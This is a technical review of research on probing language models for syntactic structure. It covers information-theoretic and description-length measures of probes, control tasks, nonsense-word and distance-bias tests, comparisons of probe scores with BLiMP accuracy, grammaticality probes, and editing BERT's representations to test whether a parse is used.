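H_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty from seeing *X*:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

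If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted *V*, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. The first inequality in the chain can then fail, because BERT's vectors can give a linear probe more usable information about the tree than the raw sentence does.

Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method computes the inverse by rebuilding a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. The vectors contain all the information needed to rebuild the text, but extracting it takes a search with the model itself, which no linear probe could carry out.

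In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied usable information to probes in reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They accepted the theorem and concluded that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They also fixed a flaw in the usual comparison with a baseline. Suppose a layer represents the tags of ambiguous words only. Those are the more interesting tags, but most words are unambiguous, so a probe on that layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors. Conditional probing gives both probes the word vectors and gives one of them the layer as well. The difference in their scores measures what the layer adds to the word vectors.

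Conditional probing helps with the question about ELMo's layers. For detailed English tags, the ordinary comparison gave the first layer a gain of 0.20 bits over the word vectors and the second layer 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the second layer's apparent weakness came from lost information about word identity, much as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the tag information that word vectors lack also lasted into much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison suggested. Conditional probing should mostly eliminate negative gains like those of Pimentel and colleagues, because a probe with both inputs doesn't have to rely on the one it can't use.

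### Description length

Usable information does not measure how many examples a probe needs to find a good function. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this in the score. In their setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label. If they already share a trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. A label predicted with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07 bits, and one predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit.

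But Bob doesn't have the probe, and its cost has to count as well. Voita and Titov use two codes for this. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training arrives at. The KL term measures how far β is from α, so a probe that needs many precisely set weights takes more bits to send. The online code sends only labels, never the weights. Alice sends a small block of labels without using a probe, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to send the next block in fewer bits, then they retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat. The codelength is the total number of bits for all the blocks, which is low if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

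They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Length, real tags | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
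| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags still took 1.6 times as many bits. Description length ranked the two correctly in all ten probe designs tested, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight. The online code gave similar results. Training with the variational code also removes units the probe doesn't need, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to find small probes by hand. On the language model's first layer, this training cut the inputs of the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones.

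Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For naming the type of a dependency link, the code was 158 thousand bits long with no context, 103 thousand with the random network's first layer and 80 thousand with the trained network's first layer. Most of the saving, 55 thousand bits, came from mixing each word with its neighbours, which a network does even without training, and the other 23 thousand came from what ELMo had learned.

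Neither measure fully settles how complex a probe should be. Usable information depends on the choice of *V*, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. Description length is less sensitive to this choice, but a researcher still has to pick a type of probe and, for the variational code, a starting distribution for its weights. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write that the probing literature never solved this problem, and show that it also arises in intervention experiments. They learned maps from a network's activations to the variables of a chosen algorithm, then tested whether changing those variables changed the output as the algorithm predicted. With flexible non-linear maps, randomly initialised language models passed the test perfectly even though they could not do the task.

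### Conclusions that hold on both views

Researchers disagree about whether probes should measure the amount of information or its accessibility, but both sides should agree that high accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has learned syntax. For Hewitt and Liang, the probe may have memorised the labels, and for Pimentel and colleagues, the information was already in the sentence.

The evidence from both sides also suggests that tagging is a poor test of syntax. Word vectors without context gave 93.7 percent accuracy in English, and fastText removed most of the uncertainty about tags in all eleven languages. Context matters more for dependency relations, so a network can contribute more to predicting them.

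When a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, it is reasonable to conclude that training makes syntax easier for a small probe to extract. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend studying this ease of extraction. But a score a few points higher on one layer than on another doesn't justify saying that the first layer "contains more syntax".

This supports a modest interpretation of the structural probe's score, which measures how well distances under a single linear map predict the parse tree. The probe tests a specific hypothesis about how accessible the tree is, and a larger probe would test a different one. Hewitt and Liang did not measure the structural probe's selectivity. Their bilinear probe, which has about a million parameters but no hidden layer, predicted 82.4 percent of random links, so a probe can memorise without a hidden layer. The structural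 probe may be less prone to memorising, since one set of distances can't easily express rules like "link to the last word", but that would need its own test.

### Controls in recent work

Researchers still commonly use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, presents it as the standard baseline. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tests BERT and a Llama-family model on five word-level tasks and reports clearly lower accuracy on control tasks than on real ones. Other researchers use description length, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, reports both selectivity and a lower bound on mutual information.

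Many recent controls, unlike Hewitt and Liang's, don't require every occurrence of a word to have the same label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, describes a control task as giving inputs random labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes choose among three labels with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91, and the average fell to 0.332, or chance, after the researchers shuffled the labels. Labels shuffled example by example have no pattern that carries over to new data, so any probe should fail on them, however much it can memorise. Shuffling labels this way can expose a mistake in the evaluation, but it can't show whether the probe relies on word identity.

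A better control preserves any shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states in a model's written-out reasoning lead to success. The obvious shortcut is position, since states at some positions lead to success more often than states at others. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

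*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-type controls don't apply to its character-counting task, because a probe could not learn the labels by memorising words. Whether a control is needed depends on the shortcuts a task allows, and testing on held-out data can reveal some failures without one. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 non-linear probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only 165 generalised, and the other 426 did very badly on test data.

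*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a baseline that predicts the labels from short strings of characters in the text, without a network, to test whether the representations make a property easier to predict than the text does. Artificial languages allow tighter control because researchers can calculate exactly how accurate a shortcut would be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 on strings of nested brackets, a simple stand-in for nested clauses. Control probes trained on label sequences taken from other strings scored within 0.001 of 0.2423, the best accuracy possible from position alone.

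## Probes tested on controlled sentences

A structural probe's UUAS is an average over every link in ordinary text, and two cues other than syntax, word meaning and closeness, predict many of those links. Given only the words *chef*, *cooked* and *soup*, in any order, a reader could guess that *chef* is the subject, because chefs cook soup. In Hewitt and Manning's newspaper sentences, linking each word to the next recovered about half the links in the tree.

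A probe could use both cues and score well on average, yet fail on sentences where those cues are misleading, because such sentences contribute little to the average. Researchers can check for this by writing sentences in which one cue changes and the others stay the same. Unlike control tasks, which keep the sentences and replace the labels, this method changes the sentences and keeps the labels correct.

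### Nonsense words in grammatical frames

Linguists have long used nonsense to separate grammar from meaning. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example *Colourless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical but makes no sense. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used invented words instead of real ones, as Lewis Carroll did in his poem "Jabberwocky". A reader of Carroll's line about slithy toves that gyre and gimble can tell that the toves do the gyring without knowing what either word means.

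They started with a list of one-syllable pseudowords that look like English words and added regular endings by rule, which gave them 1,361 words. They then took the test sentences of a hand-parsed web treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random pseudowords of the same detailed category, so that a plural noun replaced a plural noun. Words such as *the* and *of* stayed in place, and the correct tree did not change.

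They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and the other, Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser, by UUAS. The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two of the baselines ignored which words were in the sentence. One linked neighbouring words, and the other always gave the most common tree for a sentence of that length. Another baseline combined fastText vectors with each word's position, so it had no information about a word's neighbours.

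The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of the fastText baseline. The structural probe did worse. Its leads over the most common tree, a baseline that uses only sentence length, were already small on ordinary text, and they shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. GPT-2's correlation of 0.580 was below the 0.584 from linking neighbouring words.

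Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes rely partly on meaning, so nobody should cite the probes' scores as evidence about syntax. They make no claim about the models themselves. They argue that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this. Even a near-perfect score would not satisfy them, because an undirected tree without link types is such a simplified form of syntax. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others, so guesses are more likely to be right. With directions and 36 link types, there are just over a billion possible trees.

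Part of the drop may come from the way language models split unfamiliar words, such as these pseudowords, into pieces. When this happened, the probe received only the first piece's vector. GPT-2 can't use later text, so its vector for the first piece of an invented plural could not reflect a final *s* in a later piece. This might help explain why GPT-2 did worst.

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) made nonsense sentences from real words. They replaced each content word with one that appeared elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same type of link to its head and the same types of link to its dependents. A verb with an object could therefore be replaced only by another verb that takes an object. Earlier nonsense datasets had not ensured this, and many of their sentences were ungrammatical. In the largest human check, on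 German, annotators accepted 72.5 percent of the new sentences as grammatical, compared with 9.5 percent of sentences from an older method.

Arps and colleagues made such treebanks for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and tested a probe that predicts directed, labelled trees. The probe scored lower on them but kept most of its performance, which they take as a sign that it learns syntax independently of meaning. The drop was larger for models that predict the next word than for models like BERT, and larger for finding links between words than for naming the types of those links.

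These results are more favourable to probes than the Jabberwocky ones, but the test is also easier. A real word in an absurd sentence keeps its usual grammatical roles, which a model has learned from other sentences, whereas a pseudoword has only its ending and position. So probes may depend more on familiarity with the words than on whether the sentence makes sense. Many studies still don't separate these cues. *Derivational Probing* (2025) lists meaning as an uncontrolled influence in its limitations section and recommends Jabberwocky sentences for future work.

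### Swapping in synonyms

Around the same time, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested much smaller changes. They replaced up to three words in a sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and used an automatic parser to choose replacements that disturbed the tree as little as possible. They tried several versions of each sentence and recorded the largest drop in the probe's score. These are the average drops in UUAS over six English datasets, with up to two words replaced:

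| Representation | Drop in UUAS (points) |
|---|---|
| Word2Vec (no context) | 11 |
| GloVe (no context) | 24 |
| BERT, last layer | 16 |
| BERT, ninth layer from the end | 28 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 18 |
| RoBERTa, ninth layer from the end | 21 |

The correlation between true and predicted distances fell by less than 0.01 in every case. La Malfa and colleagues argue that correlation is a poor measure of this kind of damage, and cite two clearly different trees whose distances have a correlation of 0.65. The structural probe's losses on Jabberwocky sentences are also differences in correlation, so they may be larger than they look.

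Whether the models' syntax was fragile, as the study's title claims, is less clear. The main probes had three layers and around ten million parameters, so they could learn a lot themselves. GloVe and Word2Vec ignore context, yet probes on them scored only slightly below probes on BERT. Some replacements also broke the grammar, such as the one that changed *close to the Hudson River* to *finis to the Hudson River*. The drops are worst cases, so they can't be compared with the average drop on nonsense words. The study is best read as a warning about large probes on representations from 2013 to 2019.

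### How closeness produces a wrong link

In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the subject is *mouse*, but *cat* is next to the verb. The tree has five links: *The*–*mouse*, *mouse*–*moves*, *mouse*–*cat*, *by*–*cat* and *the*–*cat*.

Suppose a probe's predicted distance is 70 percent the true distance in the tree and 30 percent the number of words from one to the other. No real probe follows such a simple rule, but it shows what a moderate bias can do. The closest pairs that matter are:

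| Pair | Distance in the tree | Distance in the sentence | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The*–*mouse* | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| *the*–*cat* | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| *by*–*cat* | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| *mouse*–*cat* | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| *cat*–*moves* | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| *mouse*–*moves* | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |

To build the minimum spanning tree, we link the pairs in order of predicted distance. The first four links are correct and connect every word except *moves*. The next is *cat*–*moves*, which completes the tree but gives *moves* the wrong subject. (*Mouse*–*by* and *by*–*the* also have a predicted distance of 1.7, but either would close a loop.) The probe recovers four of the five correct links, for a UUAS of 80 percent.

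The error depends on how strong the bias is. If closeness has weight *w* and the tree has weight 1 − *w*, the predicted distance is 2 − *w* for *cat*–*moves* and 1 + 3*w* for *mouse*–*moves*. The wrong link, *cat*–*moves*, has the shorter predicted distance when *w* exceeds one quarter. A longer phrase between the subject and the verb would lower that threshold.

### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

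Diego-Simón and colleagues measured this bias in their 2025 study of structural and polar probes. They generated 80,000 sentences from a shared vocabulary, most of them with one of three structures nested one to three levels deep:

| Structure | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | *The mouse by the cat moves* | *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* |
| Centre embedding | *The mouse that the cat chases moves* | *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* |
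| Right branching | *The cat believes that the mouse moves* | *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* |

Each added prepositional phrase puts another noun between the main subject and its verb. Centre embedding also separates them, but keeps the innermost subject next to its verb. Right branching adds depth without separating any subject from its verb. Simple sentences with extra adverbs, such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, add distance without adding a noun. The researchers also made ungrammatical copies by giving the main verb the wrong form.

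Both probes were trained on ordinary web text, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. The test on the controlled sentences was whether the predicted tree contained the link between a subject and its verb.

Distance had a large effect. In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of only three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These sentences have no competing noun, so the adverbs must lower accuracy in some other way, most obviously by increasing the distance. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that a probe relies less on surface cues when it also has to learn link types.

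In web text, accuracy also fell as the head of a link got deeper in the tree, and at depth ten the probes did about as well as distances between raw activations without a probe. Because links can be both long and deep, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict which links the polar probe would find, and link length and depth were its most useful inputs. The innermost subject and verb in the centre-embedded sentences are a better test of depth alone because they are always adjacent, and accuracy on them still fell with more nesting. Raw activations did as well as the probes on these pairs, probably because of that adjacency.

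Distance outweighs depth when the two have opposing effects. Within a centre-embedded sentence, the inner links are deeper but shorter, and the probes found them more often than the outer ones. In right-branching sentences, where the distance stays the same, accuracy declined with depth but recovered somewhat in the last clause. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this pattern to human memory for lists, which is best for the first and last items.

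One intervening noun was enough to cause errors like the one in the worked example. The polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns. Because a tree can't contain a loop, a probe that links *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat* has to leave out the correct link between the two nouns. The polar probe also tended to attach the preposition to the wrong word. BERT-large, which uses the context on both sides of each word, reduced the problem somewhat.

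The probe made more errors when the last noun had the same number as the subject, and the difference was highly significant at every level of nesting. For example, *The mouse by the cat moves* is harder for the probe than *The mice by the cat move*, where only *mice* fits the verb. Ungrammatical verb forms, as in *The mouse by the cat move*, also raised the error rate. The probe's distances therefore seem to reflect whether a noun and a verb match in form, as well as how they connect in the tree.

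A word's predictability had little effect on probe accuracy. The researchers measured predictability as surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives the word after the preceding text. In the controlled sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. The researchers infer that probes should handle nonsense better than long or deep links. This is hard to reconcile with the Jabberwocky results unless unlikely words affect probes differently from unknown ones. The milder losses on nonsense made from real words also suggest such a difference.

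Despite these biases, the probes generally found links much more accurately than the raw activations did. They also did far better than a baseline that used the number of words between each pair, plus a little random noise, so how close the words are can't explain most of what the probes recover.

### Probe errors and model errors

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the errors. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn a bias towards short links. The models might also store trees in a non-linear form that a linear probe distorts, or they might represent these sentences incorrectly. Controlled sentences can show that distance causes an error, but they don't distinguish between these causes. Retraining the probe on text with more long links would test the first. The researchers also gave the models each sentence on its own, and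 they note that more context might produce better representations.

The probe's errors also don't show how the model would use the sentence. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that a second noun with the same number as the subject makes a language model more confident about the verb form, while it makes the probe less accurate. A model that mistook *cat* for the subject of *The mouse by the cat moves* would still predict *moves* rather than *move*. The mistake would affect its prediction only if the nouns differed in number, as in *The keys to the cabinet are here*, where taking *cabinet* as the subject would favour *is*.

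## Whether probe readings predict a model's grammatical behaviour

If probes reveal the grammar that language models use, models with better probe scores should also be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers can test this without changing anything inside a model. They measure a probe score and a behaviour score for each of many models, then check whether the two rise together.

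### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

The behaviour score usually comes from minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, *The guests who conceal every waiter donate* is grammatical and *The guests who conceal every waiter donates* is not, because the verb has to agree with the plural *guests* rather than the adjacent singular *waiter*. A model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For a model that predicts the next word, a sentence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. For models like BERT, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

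Pairing the sentences matters because probability also depends on length, word frequency and meaning. A short sentence with a common mistake can be more probable than a long, correct one on an unusual topic. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that probability is informative within a pair because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. They predicted that it would be poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that aren't paired, and confirmed this using 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese.

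The standard collection of pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, generated from templates that linguists wrote. The researchers checked the labels against the judgments of ordinary speakers. Each set tests one contrast, and the sets are grouped by grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement.

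### A comparison of 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with BLiMP accuracy in 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They used newspaper sentences to train three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, its orthogonal variant, and a head-word probe. They scored the first two by UUAS. The head-word probe also applies a linear map, but it is trained to identify the word that each word depends on. They scored it by the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), which counts a link only if its direction is right. They chose layers by probe score and applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

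Probe scores and BLiMP accuracy could correlate because some models might have better representations in general, which would raise both scores even if the trees had nothing to do with the judgments. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe whose task involves no syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which ignore context. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which measure memorisation, this probe tests a rival explanation for a correlation. The researchers also confirmed that the probe discards context by running 500 words through the models in ten different sentences each. After the probe's linear map, the vectors for a given word hardly varied.

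They then fitted a straight line, with one data point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p* | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

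On average, a model whose UUAS on the structural probe was 10 points higher had a BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher. If there were no relation, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 12 percent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the fitted line explains, with a correction that can take it below zero. It was below 5 percent for every syntax probe. The only significant slope on the full benchmark was tiny and belonged to a control probe.

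### Anaphor agreement

The researchers count 13 phenomena and repeated the regressions for each. With that many independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, at least one would be a false positive about half the time, so they applied a correction that raises the *p*-values.

After the correction, only anaphor agreement showed a significant relation. This is the agreement of words like *themselves* with their antecedents, as in *Many girls insulted themselves*, where *herself* would be wrong. The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (*p* = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268) and 0.173 for the orthogonal probe (*p* = 0.002, adjusted R² 0.364). The head-word probe showed no relation. None of the three probes predicted subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend on the syntax tree at least as much as anaphor agreement does.

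Agarwal and colleagues distrust the anaphor result because the control probe produced a similar one. The control's score predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as the choice between *broke* and *broken*, with a slope of 0.287 (*p* = 0.009, adjusted R² 0.299). If a probe for word meaning can predict one of 13 grammatical phenomena, a syntax probe's success on one is weak evidence that syntax explains it. Agarwal and colleagues add that the result could be an artifact of running many tests.

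Their caution seems right, though they have not shown that the result is spurious. Adding the control score to the regression left the structural probe's slope for anaphors almost unchanged, at 0.168, so general quality as the control probe measures it can't be the cause. But nearly all the models scored between 93 and 100 percent on these pairs, so the fit depends on small differences near the top of the scale.

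### One link at a time

A minimal pair may depend on only one link between words. The researchers therefore took the two hardest sets from each of two phenomena, agreement and filler-gap dependencies, and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link. In agreement, this link joins the subject to its verb, such as *prints* to *aggravate* in *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*. In filler-gap dependencies, it joins a question word to the verb it is separated from, such as *what* to *fixed* in *Kim saw what the boy fixed*. Replacing *what* with *that* makes this sentence ungrammatical.

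The match rate is the share of pairs on which the probe and the model both succeed or both fail. In three of the four sets, it was between 40 and 60 percent for most models. A match rate is hard to interpret without the two success rates, and one near 50 percent does not necessarily mean that the probe's and the model's results are unrelated. Suppose the probe finds the link in 90 percent of sentences and the model gets 50 percent of the pairs right. The match rate would be 50 percent if the two were unrelated, and at most 60 percent however closely they were related. The models differed widely on both success rates, so a measure that corrects for them would be more informative.

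A final test compared each model's UUAS on sentences from pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose average UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right.

### What the null result rules out

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing for trees does not reveal how much syntax a model has learned, and that tests of behaviour should remain the gold standard. The results support not using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability, but they don't show that UUAS and grammatical ability are unrelated.

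The study can't exclude a moderately strong relation, partly because the scores span a narrow range. Most of the models had a UUAS between about 65 and 80 percent on BLiMP and an accuracy between about 78 and 86 percent. The 95 percent interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.30. At a slope of 0.30, the 15-point range in UUAS would correspond to 4.5 points of accuracy, more than half the range between models.

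The effective sample is also smaller than 32, because the models come from about 13 families and are not independent: members of a family often share training data and design. The sample also mixes models that use the whole sentence with models that use only earlier words, which could hide a relation within either group. Including partly trained models would widen the spread, but nearly everything improves during training, so a correlation found that way would need an even better control.

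*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies of syntax in language models, found that models that do well on one BLiMP phenomenon tend to do well on the others, and that larger models and those trained on more data generally score higher. If BLiMP accuracy mostly reflects general ability, any contribution from better trees will be hard to isolate.

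A model can also pass a minimal pair without using a tree. In both agreement examples above, it could get the answer by making the verb agree with the first noun, *guests* or *prints*. This shortcut would fail on *Near the guests the waiter waits*, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety. So when the probe misses the critical link and the model still gets the pair right, the model may have the link in a form the probe can't extract, or it may have solved the pair some other way.

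The opposite mismatch, where the probe finds the link and the model fails, is also ambiguous. A next-word model computes the probability of *donate* from the words before it. The probe measures the distance between *guests* and *donate* using the vector for *donate*, which the model computes only after it receives that word. The same problem arises when a BERT-like model predicts a hidden verb. The probe could therefore find the link in its representations even if the ones that produced the prediction lacked it.

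Determining which of these explanations is right requires intervening on a model, not just comparing models. In one such intervention, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified three small components of one model, which raised or maintained its accuracy on filler-gap pairs.

### Probes for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 use probes to predict whether a whole sentence is grammatical, which is closer to a model's grammatical behaviour than recovering a syntax tree.

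In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 next-word models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the last-layer representation of each sentence's final punctuation mark and used a mass-mean probe, a very simple probe that needs no iterative training. The probe is the direction θ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average representation of the grammatical sentences and μ₀ is that of the ungrammatical ones. Once the representations are centred, the probe classifies a new sentence *x* as grammatical if θᵀ*x* is positive.

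They fitted this probe to 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. Probes succeeded on 13 percent of the 67 sets in the smallest model and 94 percent in the largest Qwen3 model. This criterion for success is fairly lenient, though. In later tests on the five models with the strongest results, average accuracy in English was about 67 percent, where guessing would give 50.

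Li and Kim compared the probe with sentence probability by counting how often each gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher score. Probability did better in small models, by up to 13.4 points. The gap narrowed as model size increased and then reversed, with the probe ahead by up to 6.9 points. The probe did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly every model, and probability did better on others, so each measure seems to capture something the other misses.

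In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a more flexible linear probe and a very different source of ungrammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained the probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. For each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they chose the layer where the probe worked best on such sentences, usually one near the middle.

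Although few real mistakes look like this damage, the probe carried over to tests that linguists had written. These are the ranges across the six models:

| Test | Measure | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs | Accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired | AUROC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, unpaired | AUROC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, unpaired | AUROC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

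An AUROC of 0.5 means that a score ranks grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones no better than chance. In the first two rows, probability does much worse on the same BLiMP sentences when they aren't paired, as Hu and colleagues predicted. The probe loses accuracy too, but much less.

Probability was still more accurate than the probe on anaphor pairs (98 or 99 percent, compared with 90 to 98 percent) and on ellipsis. The probe was far better on words like *ever* that need a suitable context, such as a negative. This fits Li and Kim's finding that the better measure depends on the contrast.

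### Grammaticality or likelihood

Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so a probe might just detect low probability. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of those available and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have performed badly on new sentences, but the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.2 points.

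Implausible meanings also had little effect. Probes fitted to plausible sentences were on average 1.1 points less accurate on sentences whose verbs had nonsensical subjects or objects. However, probes fitted to grammaticality succeeded on 11 percent of tests for other properties, such as truth or plausibility, compared with 56 percent of tests for grammaticality. Li and Kim conclude that the direction reflects mainly grammaticality, mixed with general acceptability.

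Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by other means. Their probe was worse than probability at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. Its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with probability, from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and test. Both studies found that probes fitted to English worked to some extent in other languages, though how well they worked varied greatly between models in Li and Kim's study.

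The two studies used different training sentences, layers and fitting methods, so their agreement is good evidence that many larger models have a linearly decodable distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Li and Kim's lower accuracies are unsurprising, since they used a simpler probe and did not search for the best layer.

A probe learns from labels to isolate grammaticality, whereas a sentence's probability depends on everything that makes the sentence likely. The table therefore doesn't show that the models have grammatical knowledge they fail to use. Neither study changed the representations to test whether the model's predictions depend on the direction the probe found.

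These probes also do not show that the models judge sentences by building trees. Li and Kim write that nobody has linked the boundary they found between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to representations of syntactic structure, and that it is unknown how a sentence ends up on one side or the other. They suggest testing whether probes for structure fail on sentences that lie on the ungrammatical side.

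## Editing representations of syntax to test whether they are used

To test whether a network uses the syntax a probe finds, researchers can edit the network's representation of that syntax while keeping the input sentence the same. If the network relies on a parse tree stored in the representation, editing that tree should change its predictions to fit the new tree.

### Writing another parse into BERT

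Ambiguous sentences are convenient for this because a researcher can swap one correct parse for another. Tucker, Qian and Levy used sentences like *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*, where BERT predicts the missing word. The word should be *were* if the woman saw both of them fall, and *was* if she saw only the boy and the dog's fall is a separate statement. In a UD-style tree, *boy* and *dog* are one link apart for the first reading and three links apart for the second, where the path between them runs through *saw* and *falling*.

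Call the sentence's vectors at some layer *z*, the probe *p* and the chosen parse *s*′. The loss *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the chosen parse. The edit has five steps:

1. Start with a copy of the original vectors, *z*′ = *z*.
2. Run the probe on *z*′ and compute the loss *L*(*p*(*z*′), *s*′).
3. Update the copy: *z*′ ← *z*′ − δ∇*L*(*p*(*z*′), *s*′).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probe reports *s*′.
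5. Put *z*′ in place of *z* and run the remaining layers.

The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in *z*′ increases, so subtracting a small multiple of it lowers the loss. Training a probe uses the same calculation, but adjusts the probe's weights instead of the vectors. Tucker, Qian and Levy stopped after 5,000 consecutive steps without improvement. They call the result a counterfactual embedding because it represents what the vectors would have been under the other parse.

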